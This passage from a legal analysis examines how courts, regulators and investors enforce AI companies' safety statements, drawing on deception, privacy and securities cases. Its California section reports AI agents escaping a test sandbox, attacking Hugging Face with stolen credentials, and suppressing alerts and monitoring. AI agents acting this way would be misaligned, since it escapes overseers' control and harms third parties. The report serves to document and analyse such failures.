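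On March 3, 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The label lets the department keep a supplier's products out of its contracts, including the work of its contractors and their subcontractors, so it threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies as well as to the department. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court, and the courts disagreed.

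In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the first designation and permanently barred the department from enforcing the order. The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system.

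On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require bad intent because the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department argued that a refusal during active operations could cost lives, and the majority found that concern reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

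The two courts also disagreed about why Anthropic had been excluded. The California judge saw the exclusion as retaliation for the company's public statements. The appeals court held that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted it, and that the company's advocacy on AI safety had played no part. Anthropic has challenged the appeals ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned in November that unless and until that challenge succeeds, government contractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk.

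On either account, Anthropic lost business by keeping a promise. Everything reputation needs to work was present, since the department knew exactly what Anthropic had refused and could respond by withdrawing contracts, which it did. But the department wanted the opposite of what the promise protected. The people who benefit from limits on surveillance are mostly not Anthropic's customers, just as the fishermen were not customers of the electroplating firm. Commercial pressure favors whatever the paying customer wants, and a large customer may want a pledge broken.

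Consumers reacted in the other direction, at least at first. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, which Altman said included similar limits. The app-tracking company Sensor Tower estimated that US removals of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled from one day to the next, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. However, deleting a free app costs no money, and a one-day jump doesn't measure lost subscriptions. The shopping experiment suggests that such a reaction may fade within weeks.

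### Staff who leave or speak out

Employees are better placed than customers to punish a broken pledge. They can see conduct that the company does not publish, and experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. Some employees also took the job because of the pledge, so a company that abandons it changes the terms on which they agreed to work. In the economists' account, a firm that cheats its employees ends up paying more for labor.

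In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team.

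Leike's resignation made the problem public. Outsiders checking compliance could not have done so, because the team's share of computing power was internal information. But the resignation did not restore the team. A departure also removes one of the people best able to notice the next breach, and the company may fill the vacancy with someone who cares less about breaches.

Nobody seems to have measured how much such departures hurt an AI company. The effects would appear in salaries, unfilled posts and slower research, but companies do not publish those figures in a form that outsiders could link to a pledge. The threat of resignation probably has more effect than resignation. Google made its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance after protests by employees who still worked there.

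The threat is weaker when staff blame competition across the industry, as Coxon did, and not only their own employer. A researcher who blames the whole industry has no better company to move to, and Anthropic's rivals gain no hiring advantage from its lapses.

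## Consumer deception claims over safety statements

Customers and staff punish a broken pledge only if they notice it and care. A state attorney general can also sue over one, usually without finding anyone who lost money by believing the company. The state must prove that the company's statements were likely to mislead ordinary people about something that mattered to them.

### The test for deception

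The FTC's 1983 policy statement divides the test for deception into three parts, and many states use a similar test. First, the agency looks for a representation, omission or practice that conveyed a message to consumers. The message can be explicit, like a sentence on a website, or implied, as when an advertisement shows a child using a product alone. An omission counts if the company said enough to create an impression that the missing fact would have corrected, so a company that never mentioned safety usually doesn't meet this test by omission.

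The agency then asks whether the message was likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. It doesn't have to show that the message fooled anyone or that the company meant it to. It considers an advertisement as a whole, so accurate fine print may not be enough to correct a false headline. If the company was addressing children or sick people, the agency asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the message. It disregards foolish readings, and the policy statement gives the example of the rare customer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

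Finally, the message must be material. The FTC presumes that explicit claims and claims about health or safety are material, though the company can try to prove otherwise. Florida's courts word this requirement differently, asking whether the deception works to the consumer's "detriment", according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI.

Suppose a chatbot company's website says that a trained person reviews every conversation in which a teenager mentions self-harm. If the company employs no reviewers, a state can prove all three parts of a deception claim, because the statement is false, parents could reasonably believe it, and it concerns safety. The state could also win if the company once had reviewers and dismissed them but left the page up. It would have a harder case if the page promised reviewers by June, because a statement of intention is deceptive only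 if the company did not mean it, had no reasonable basis for it, or kept repeating it after giving up. If the page said only that the company cares deeply about teenagers, the company would probably win by arguing that this is puffery.

Whether words are puffery depends partly on what surrounds them. In 2000 a US appeals court ruled on Pizza Hut's claim that its rival Papa John's had engaged in false advertising with the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan alone was puffery but became a factual claim once Papa John's ran it beside advertisements comparing the two chains' dough and sauce. (Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the comparison affected what anyone bought.) A company that writes "built with safety in mind" above a list of named safeguards may likewise turn its slogan into a factual claim.

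A state can bring a deception claim over a statement made to the general public. A contract claim would require a promise to a particular person, but deception law protects the public's ability to choose based on accurate information. Private plaintiffs have less freedom to sue than officials. Since California voters amended the state's Unfair Competition Law in 2004, a private person can sue under it only after losing money or property, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general.

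### Whether the 2023 AI commitments pass the test

Some argue that the 2023 White House commitments are enforceable under this test because each company made a public statement about its conduct on safety. On this view, a company that kept advertising its commitments while releasing its best model untested would be deceiving its customers.

The argument covers fewer of the promises than it first seems to. Where a promise lets the company judge its own compliance, a state would have to prove that nobody could honestly have reached the company's conclusion. The presumption that safety claims are material also works best when the buyer is the person at risk. A promise to guard model weights mainly protects strangers, and a company could try to show from surveys or sales figures that its customers chose it for other reasons. Harm to strangers does little damage to a company's reputation, and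 materiality is harder to prove for the same reason. The difficulty is probably smaller in court, because a hospital or bank that builds its services on a model has its own reasons to care whether the developer controls it.

The FTC can rarely win a penalty for a first deception, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to win refunds for consumers. No regulator seems to have sued over the text of the 2023 commitments. The states that sued OpenAI in 2026 relied mainly on its marketing and its own published policies, which customers are more likely to see.

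### How the FTC made privacy promises binding

People who expect the FTC to enforce AI pledges can point to its privacy enforcement as a precedent. In the 1990s no general federal law controlled what websites did with personal information, but many sites published privacy policies, and the FTC treated breaches of those policies as deception.

The FTC's first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, a site where people built their own web pages. GeoCities had told members that it would not share certain details from its registration form without their permission. The FTC alleged that GeoCities had passed those details to outside marketers. GeoCities denied the allegations but settled without paying a fine, agreeing to post a clear notice of what it collected and to get parents' consent before collecting information from children.

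The case against the drug maker Eli Lilly shows that a company can break such a promise by accident. Lilly ran an email service that reminded patients to take medicines such as the antidepressant Prozac, and its privacy policies promised to keep their information confidential. In June 2001 an employee announced the end of the service in an email that displayed the addresses of all 669 subscribers. The FTC alleged that the promise of confidentiality implied reasonable precautions, and that Lilly had not adequately trained or supervised the employee. It did not claim that Lilly had meant to expose anyone. In 2002 Lilly accepted an order to run a security program with annual reviews, again without a federal fine.

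Facebook was the first company to pay a large penalty, because it was already under an FTC order. In 2011 the FTC accused it of eight deceptions, including a redesign that made public some information that users had marked as private. The final order, issued in 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside assessments of its privacy program for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order because users believed they could limit their information to friends, when apps those friends used could still collect it. Facebook paid $5 billion and agreed to create a privacy committee on its board and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally certify compliance. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two, and the dissenters thought it too lenient.

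The outside assessments had not prevented this. PwC, the accounting firm that carried them out, reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. By then Facebook had known for over a year that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

The privacy cases are an imperfect model for safety pledges. A privacy policy usually describes what a company does now, on the site where people hand over their data, whereas a safety framework often describes what a company will do if a future model turns out to be dangerous, and few customers read it. The closest federal case to an AI safety claim also concerned what a company told buyers about an existing product. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, of overstating its scanners' ability to detect weapons. One scanner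 had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and let some schools cancel their contracts.

### Whether a company's account of its own conduct is protected speech

A company accused of misdescribing its own conduct may argue that its statements were part of a public debate, which the US Constitution protects much more strongly than advertising. The leading case began in the 1990s, when critics accused Nike's Asian contractors of underpaying and abusing workers. Nike replied in press releases, letters to newspapers, and letters to university presidents and athletic directors. Its claims included that the workers earned at least the legal minimum and that its rules protected them from physical and sexual abuse. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws.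 He alleged that Nike's statements were false, based partly on a leaked audit of a factory in Vietnam.

Two lower courts threw the case out, but the California Supreme Court revived it in 2002, in *Kasky v. Nike*, by four votes to three. The majority held that when a business makes factual claims about its own products or operations to likely customers, or to people who influence them, those claims are commercial speech. Nike sold shoes, universities were among its customers, and it was in a better position than anyone to check the facts about its factories. The Constitution does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, so Kasky could try to prove that Nike's statements were false.

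The dissenting judges objected that Nike could be sued over any mistake in its reply, while its critics could be wrong about the factories without legal risk. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, which went to a group that monitors factories. The California ruling still stands, though it binds only that state's courts, and no court decided whether Nike had told the truth. Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report while the case was pending, which bears out part of the dissenters' worry, because a company that faces lawsuits over what it discloses may disclose less.

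The *Kasky* ruling matters to several leading AI developers because they are based in California. Under it, OpenAI's account of how it isolates the models it is testing would probably count as commercial speech if it reached customers. A prediction that AI will cure diseases or endanger humanity would not, because it is not a factual claim about the company's operations. A promise announced at the White House is harder to classify, because its immediate audience was the government but the companies knew that customers would hear it too.

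### New Mexico's two cases against Meta

In 2026 New Mexico took deception claims against a large technology company to two juries. In the first case, filed in December 2023, the state alleged that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, knew its platforms exposed children to sexual exploitation and damaged their mental health, but told the public they were safer than they were. ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* describes the evidence as internal documents and testimony from experts and former employees. State investigators had also opened accounts in the names of invented children, and the state alleged that these accounts attracted sexual messages.

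The focus on Meta's own statements helped the state avoid a legal obstacle. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users publish, so Meta could invoke it against a claim that the company should pay for a predator's message. Section 230 does not protect a company's statements about itself.

In March the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act through deceptive and unconscionable conduct. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, totaling $375 million. Meta said it works hard to keep people safe and has been open about the difficulty of finding harmful content.

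In August, after a second phase of the trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, including $420 million for young people's treatment. WTOP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that he also told Meta to limit how chatbots interact with children and to cap the hours that users under 17 can spend on its platforms. But he refused to order changes to Meta's algorithm or to features such as endless scrolling, citing Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). These laws had not stopped the state from punishing Meta for what it said about its platforms, but they did limit how far the judge could redesign them. Meta said it would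 appeal.

The second case was about privacy and arose from Cambridge Analytica, for which the FTC had already fined Facebook. In September a different jury found nearly 43.9 million willful violations of the same act, and on October 21 Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that the judge relied on 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years, many of them by Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer. Facebook kept making these statements after employees warned that it could not live up to them.

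One of the 26 was very close to a public safety pledge. After the scandal, Facebook promised to tell users when apps had misused their data. According to the judge's order, it told users about two apps out of thousands. The promise was easy to check because it specified when Facebook had to act and whom it had to notify, and the company's own records showed how often it had done so.

The judge also quoted Zuckerberg's private messages. In one, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*, he suggested giving users a chance to change their privacy settings "but obviously don't encourage it". The people who scored the AI commitments compared public documents with public conduct, and outsiders could not have found such a message that way.

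Meta says it will appeal this judgment as well. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit a "tax on speech", according to Common Dreams' *'Historic Day'*. This resembles Nike's old argument, and it may succeed for some of the statements. The jury's findings also covered Facebook's statements about misinformation and hate speech, where a promise to remove "harmful" posts is close to a statement of opinion. The argument is weaker for the promise to notify users.

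### How the count of violations sets the penalty

Both New Mexico cases had the same maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, but the theoretical penalty in the second was about 585 times as large, entirely because of the number of violations counted. The state had argued that Facebook's public statements deceived everyone in New Mexico, including people who didn't use the site. If the jury based its total on the 26 statements, it found almost 1.7 million violations per statement, in a state of about 2.1 million people. Other ways of counting would have produced very different penalties.

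| What the court might count | Number | Penalty at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive statements | 26 | $130,000 |
| New Mexico users whose data Cambridge Analytica may have received | 348,472 | $1.74 billion |
| Violations the jury found | 43,899,725 | $219.5 billion |

Judge Mathew accepted the jury's count of violations and held that the conduct justified the maximum rate, then cut the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta for no more than $3.45 billion. Meta argues that a penalty much larger than its figure would violate constitutional limits on fines. It also objects that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them. That objection is weak against the finding of deception, which requires only that the statements were likely to mislead, but much stronger against the count,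 because multiplying a statement by the population assumes that the population heard it.

New Mexico was awarded more than the states that settled. In August, 47 states and several territories agreed to a settlement with Meta worth up to $17.1 billion, mostly over children's safety. About $459 million of that, shared among all of them, covered Cambridge Analytica. New Mexico's judgment is more than 50 times that amount, and it grows by 15% a year, roughly $10.3 million a day, until Meta pays. An appeal could take three or four years and could reduce or eliminate the judgment.

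Investors reacted little to the rulings. Meta's shares rose after the March verdict, slipped about half a percent after the August ruling, then regained most of the loss, and were up 2% after the $25 billion order in October, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. The state's lawyers had argued that Meta would change only if the penalty was large enough to move its share price. The first verdict was less than 1% of Meta's roughly $60 billion profit in 2025, and $25 billion is about five months' profit. But the share price is a poor guide to what the October order will cost Meta, because investors already knew the jury's count, they may have expected a worse figure or a successful appeal, and Meta was due to report its earnings the same day.

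### The suits over ChatGPT

Other states have used the same kind of law against OpenAI. Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, naming both the company and Altman personally. Its deception claim under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act starts from OpenAI's own marketing, including the company's description of safety as "core to our mission", a LinkedIn post saying "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida also cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a farm or manage a user's health without disclosing that it can be wrong.

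To counter these statements, Florida cites evidence about accuracy and safety. On accuracy, it cites an international study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events, though the study supports the claim only loosely because it covered several companies' chatbots. On safety, it cites researchers who posed as teenagers and, after a brief warning, received personalized plans for drug use and extreme dieting. It alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not check users' ages, and that the parental controls OpenAI added in September 2025 work only if the family chooses to link accounts. It also describes the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. In his family's lawsuit, OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death, saying that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

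Besides the penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, Florida wants damages, repayment of money to consumers, forfeited profits and an order to stop the practices. The penalties apply only to willful violations, but under Florida law a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so the state doesn't have to prove a deliberate lie. The state says it is making no federal claim, which should help it keep the case in a Florida court.

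A footnote in Florida's complaint supports the advice to save dated copies of web pages. ChatGPT's settings once described its memory feature, which draws on a user's past conversations, as making the chatbot "more helpful as you chat". The wording has since changed to the milder claim that the feature makes responses more relevant.

Texas followed in October with a suit under its Deceptive Trade Practices–Consumer Protection Act, also naming Altman. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and safe while releasing an undertrained product without adequate guardrails. It contrasts this with the company's 2015 founding promise to develop AI for the public's benefit. Texas wants an injunction and financial penalties. OpenAI replied that it had worked with experts to reduce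 risks and build safeguards, and that it was committed to working with states on industry-wide policies.

On October 14, eight more states (Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and failed to disclose that it could reinforce delusions or give dangerous medical advice. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models share human values. Such an order would go far beyond correcting a misleading statement, and Judge Biedscheid's refusal to redesign Meta's feeds suggests courts may resist it.

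OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people are ones "many other AI products lack", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter guardrails and parental controls. Such improvements may limit what a court orders next, but they don't show that OpenAI's earlier statements were true when it made them. A state might even cite them as evidence of what was missing before.

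### California and the Hugging Face intrusion

Unlike the ChatGPT suits, which are about harm to users, California's suit is about a danger to strangers. It comes closest to testing the promises in an AI developer's safety framework.

In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped the isolated environment, or sandbox, where OpenAI was testing the models. California alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed the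 incident on July 21. It says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". In a statement reported by the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the company said that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. It promised more isolated test environments and more money for stopping such behavior quickly. Later inquiries found further incidents, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

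California's complaint of November 16 relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws Kasky used against Nike, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance claim does not depend on any statement by OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens by paraphrasing the assurances it challenges. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes.

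The state alleges that OpenAI knew otherwise, or should have. It says the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, deliberately tested models without protections that it includes in the public versions, and never set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, called for. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its researchers considered important. In October OpenAI also disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

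The investigation has already produced information that no outside scorecard contained. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had published. The company reported these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California says OpenAI's response to its subpoena otherwise contained little beyond blog posts and redacted messages.

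OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did. Its complaint that California has singled it out has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their systems. Those reports could help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than other companies', but they do not address the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's description of its testing was true.

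The Eli Lilly case may help the state here. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, just as nobody at Lilly wanted to expose its patients. If OpenAI assured the public of constant oversight, a court could read that as a claim that it had ordinary monitoring in place, and the state would only have to show that the monitoring was missing. The dates of the statements will matter, because an assurance from 2025 may have been accurate for the models of that year but misleading if OpenAI repeated it in June 2026.

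Besides an injunction and forfeited profits, California wants $2,500 for each violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has named. The penalty would be about $400,000 if the court counted only the 80 losses of control, $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, and $5 billion if it counted a million Californians who saw a misleading assurance. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each communication. It struck out penalties for sales conversations because the state had not proved what the sales staff said. That ruling favors claims based on written statements, the form most safety pledges take.

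California has other legal powers over OpenAI, including under an agreement from the company's 2025 restructuring, and SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. A consumer deception claim can apply to statements that neither the agreement nor SB 53 covers.

Four days earlier, advocacy groups had used the same Unfair Competition Law in a different way. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In its opening pages, the groups quote the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and argue that people who believe this should not be allowed to continue. They don't accuse the companies there of hiding the danger. A company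 can therefore be sued over its warnings as well as its reassurances. Such warnings make a deception claim harder, because the company has not concealed the risk of catastrophe, but they don't excuse false statements about its precautions.

### Which of OpenAI's statements are specific enough

OpenAI will probably argue that many of the statements challenged in these suits are puffery. Some would be much easier for a court to find false than others.

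| Statement | State | Likely treatment | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Florida | Puffery | Hardly anything, short of an admission |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Florida | Probably puffery | Tests could show errors, but few people would take it literally |
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Florida | Disputed | Proof that the protections do not switch on for many teenagers |
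| ChatGPT's agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks | Florida | Specific, but not about safety | Benchmark results |
| OpenAI tests experimental models under constant oversight | California, in paraphrase | Specific, if the original wording is as firm | Monitoring records |
| OpenAI's safety framework provides for continuous monitoring | California | Specific | A comparison of the framework with the company's actual systems |

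The statement that ChatGPT "helps" keep teenagers safe "by default" is the most debatable one. "Helps" is a weak word, since a product can help keep someone safe without succeeding. But "by default" is a factual claim to parents that protection operates unless someone turns it off. If ChatGPT cannot tell that a user is 14, a parent could reasonably feel misled. OpenAI introduced age-prediction tools meant to apply stricter safeguards to accounts that probably belong to minors, so whether the statement was deceptive may depend on whether those tools were working when the post appeared.

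Ordinary customers are least likely to have read the statements in the table that are easiest to test. California can partly avoid this difficulty because its law also covers unlawful or unfair practices, and because the nuisance claim does not require that a customer was misled. Florida has the opposite problem, since the statements it relies on reached the public but are mostly vague. It tries to make up for this by alleging omissions, arguing that OpenAI's friendly advertising created an impression of safety that the company should have corrected. This argument is plausible as applied to parents but weaker on accuracy, because ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes.

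### The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement on AI accuracy that depends on the first part of the deception test. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had told the agency to explain when state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception. Under the order's reasoning, a developer could be deceiving users who expect accuracy if it altered a model's accurate answers to comply with a state law, such as one against discriminatory results. Federal law would then preempt, or override, the state law.

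Critics object that developers can't have broken a claim of accuracy because they never made one. Most developers warn users that their models make errors. The FTC could reply that selling a chatbot as a source of answers implies that the company has not knowingly made the answers worse. That might be true of a company whose advertisements promise reliable research, and Florida's evidence about OpenAI's marketing would help to show it for OpenAI. But the implication has to come from what a particular company told its customers, and the FTC would be presuming it for a whole industry.

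The objection also applies to the states. If the FTC may infer a promise of accuracy merely from the sale of a chatbot, a state attorney general could infer a promise of safety in the same way, and a developer that had made no pledge could face a deception claim. If courts instead require an actual statement, companies that publish detailed safety commitments will face more legal risk than companies that publish none.

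## Investor claims over safety statements

People who bought a company's shares can also sue over its safety statements. When the danger is to people who aren't customers, investors can more easily show that a false statement was material than consumers can. A dam that collapses on a village, for example, can cost shareholders billions even if no customer is hurt.

### What an investor has to prove

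Most US securities fraud suits rely on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under a 1934 law. The rule covers almost anything a company tells the market, including on web pages and in interviews. The investor must first show that the company made a false statement or left out a fact needed to keep its statement from misleading. The falsehood or omission must also be material, which under the Supreme Court's test means that the truth would have significantly changed the overall picture for investors.

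The investor must also show that the company intended to deceive or was reckless, which is the hardest point to prove in most cases over safety statements. Since 1995 investors have had to set out specific evidence of intent or recklessness in the complaint, before discovery gives them access to internal documents. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) the Supreme Court added that the inference of fraud must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Investors suing over a safety pledge therefore usually need to find an employee who warned the executives or a report that reached them.

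The last two elements are reliance and loss. Few investors read a safety policy, but since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) courts have presumed that anyone who buys a widely traded share relies on its price, and that the price reflects what the company has said publicly. To prove loss, the investor must show that the price fell because the truth came out, not just that they paid too much. Investors usually do this with an event study.

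A company faces a stricter rule when it sells shares to the public. It must first file a registration statement with the SEC, most of which is the prospectus given to buyers. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement without proving intent. The Supreme Court has called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

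| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Almost any public statement | The registration statement |
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | None needed against the company; directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving reasonable care |
| Reliance | Required, but often presumed | Generally not required |
| Loss | The investor must prove that the falsehood caused it | The company must prove that something else caused it |
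| Who can sue | People who bought or sold the company's securities | People whose shares came from the registered sale |

### Where courts draw the line

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had published its rate of accidents causing lost workdays, which it said was better than the industry average. Shareholders alleged that Massey kept the rate low by failing to report accidents. The company argued that its safety statements were puffery, but in *In re Massey Energy* (2012) a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. Massey's new owner settled for $265 million, so no jury decided whether the statements were false.

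Massey's vaguer language fared better in court. Days after the explosion, the company told investors that it did not condone violations of mine safety rules and that "we strive to be in compliance with all regulations at all times". Prosecutors later charged its chief executive, Don Blankenship, over that statement. In 2015 a jury acquitted him of those charges but convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. Criminal cases require stronger proof than civil ones, but the word "strive" also made the statement harder to prove false.

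Two weeks after the Massey explosion, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. BP, which had hired the rig, had told investors that its new safety management system governed "how every BP project, site, operation and facility is managed". Shareholders alleged that the system did not apply to rigs BP hired from contractors, including this one. A federal judge in Houston dismissed some of their claims but let the claim about the system's scope proceed. The word "every" mattered because the shareholders could check it against the list of sites the system covered.

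The BP shareholders' claims over statements made before the disaster survived dismissal, but in 2015 a federal appeals court refused to let them sue as a class. The court reasoned that some investors would have bought BP shares even if they had known the true risk, so each would have to prove a separate loss. BP paid more for its statements after the explosion, when it told investors that about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking, although its own estimates were much higher. It paid $175 million to settle the class action over the period after the spill began, and $525 million to settle with the SEC.

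In 2016 the government barred the insurer Cigna from enrolling new Medicare members because of serious violations, and its share price fell. Shareholders sued, citing an annual report that mentioned Cigna's "policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements" and a code of ethics that stressed integrity. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) a federal appeals court in New York rejected the suit, calling these "banal and vague corporate statements" that "do not invite reasonable reliance".

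Massey's accident rate and BP's statement using the word "every" could be checked against records, but Cigna's statements that it had compliance policies could be true even if it broke the rules. The court also noted that Cigna had surrounded its statements with warnings about how complicated the rules were, which suggested caution more than confidence. BP and Massey, by contrast, spoke after fatal accidents. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and a fire at a Massey mine killed two in 2006. Investors therefore had reason to ask whether safety had improved, and even a fairly general reassurance means more in answer to that question.

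The distinction is not perfectly clean, because Cigna's statement that it had compliance procedures was also a factual claim, yet the court found it too generic to mislead anyone. The rulings for the Massey and BP shareholders came from trial judges who had to assume that the allegations were true, so those rulings establish only that such statements can support a claim. By this standard, an AI developer that says it takes safety seriously is in Cigna's position, while one that says it tests every model before release is closer to BP's.

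### What the SEC recovered from Boeing and Vale

The SEC can bring a case where shareholders' claims might fail, because it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money. Under part of the Securities Act of 1933, it needs to show only negligence.

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A month later Boeing assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal review had already found that the plane's flight-control software posed a continuing safety problem, and Boeing was redesigning it. Without those facts, the assurance could have passed for puffery. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157. The SEC found that Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, then told investors there had been no gaps in the plane's certification, despite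 evidence to the contrary. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

The other case involved the Brazilian mining company Vale, whose dam at Brumadinho collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale had told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that all its dams had been certified as stable. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated the safety audits behind those certificates for years. Vale denied the allegations but agreed in 2023 to pay $55.9 million, including a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in returned gains and interest. The total was less than 2% of the more than $4 billion in market value that, according to the SEC, Vale lost because of the collapse.

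The Vale case is also relevant to AI developers that cite outside evaluations of their models. A certificate makes a safety statement more believable, which also makes the company easier to sue if it knows the evaluation was unsound.

### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

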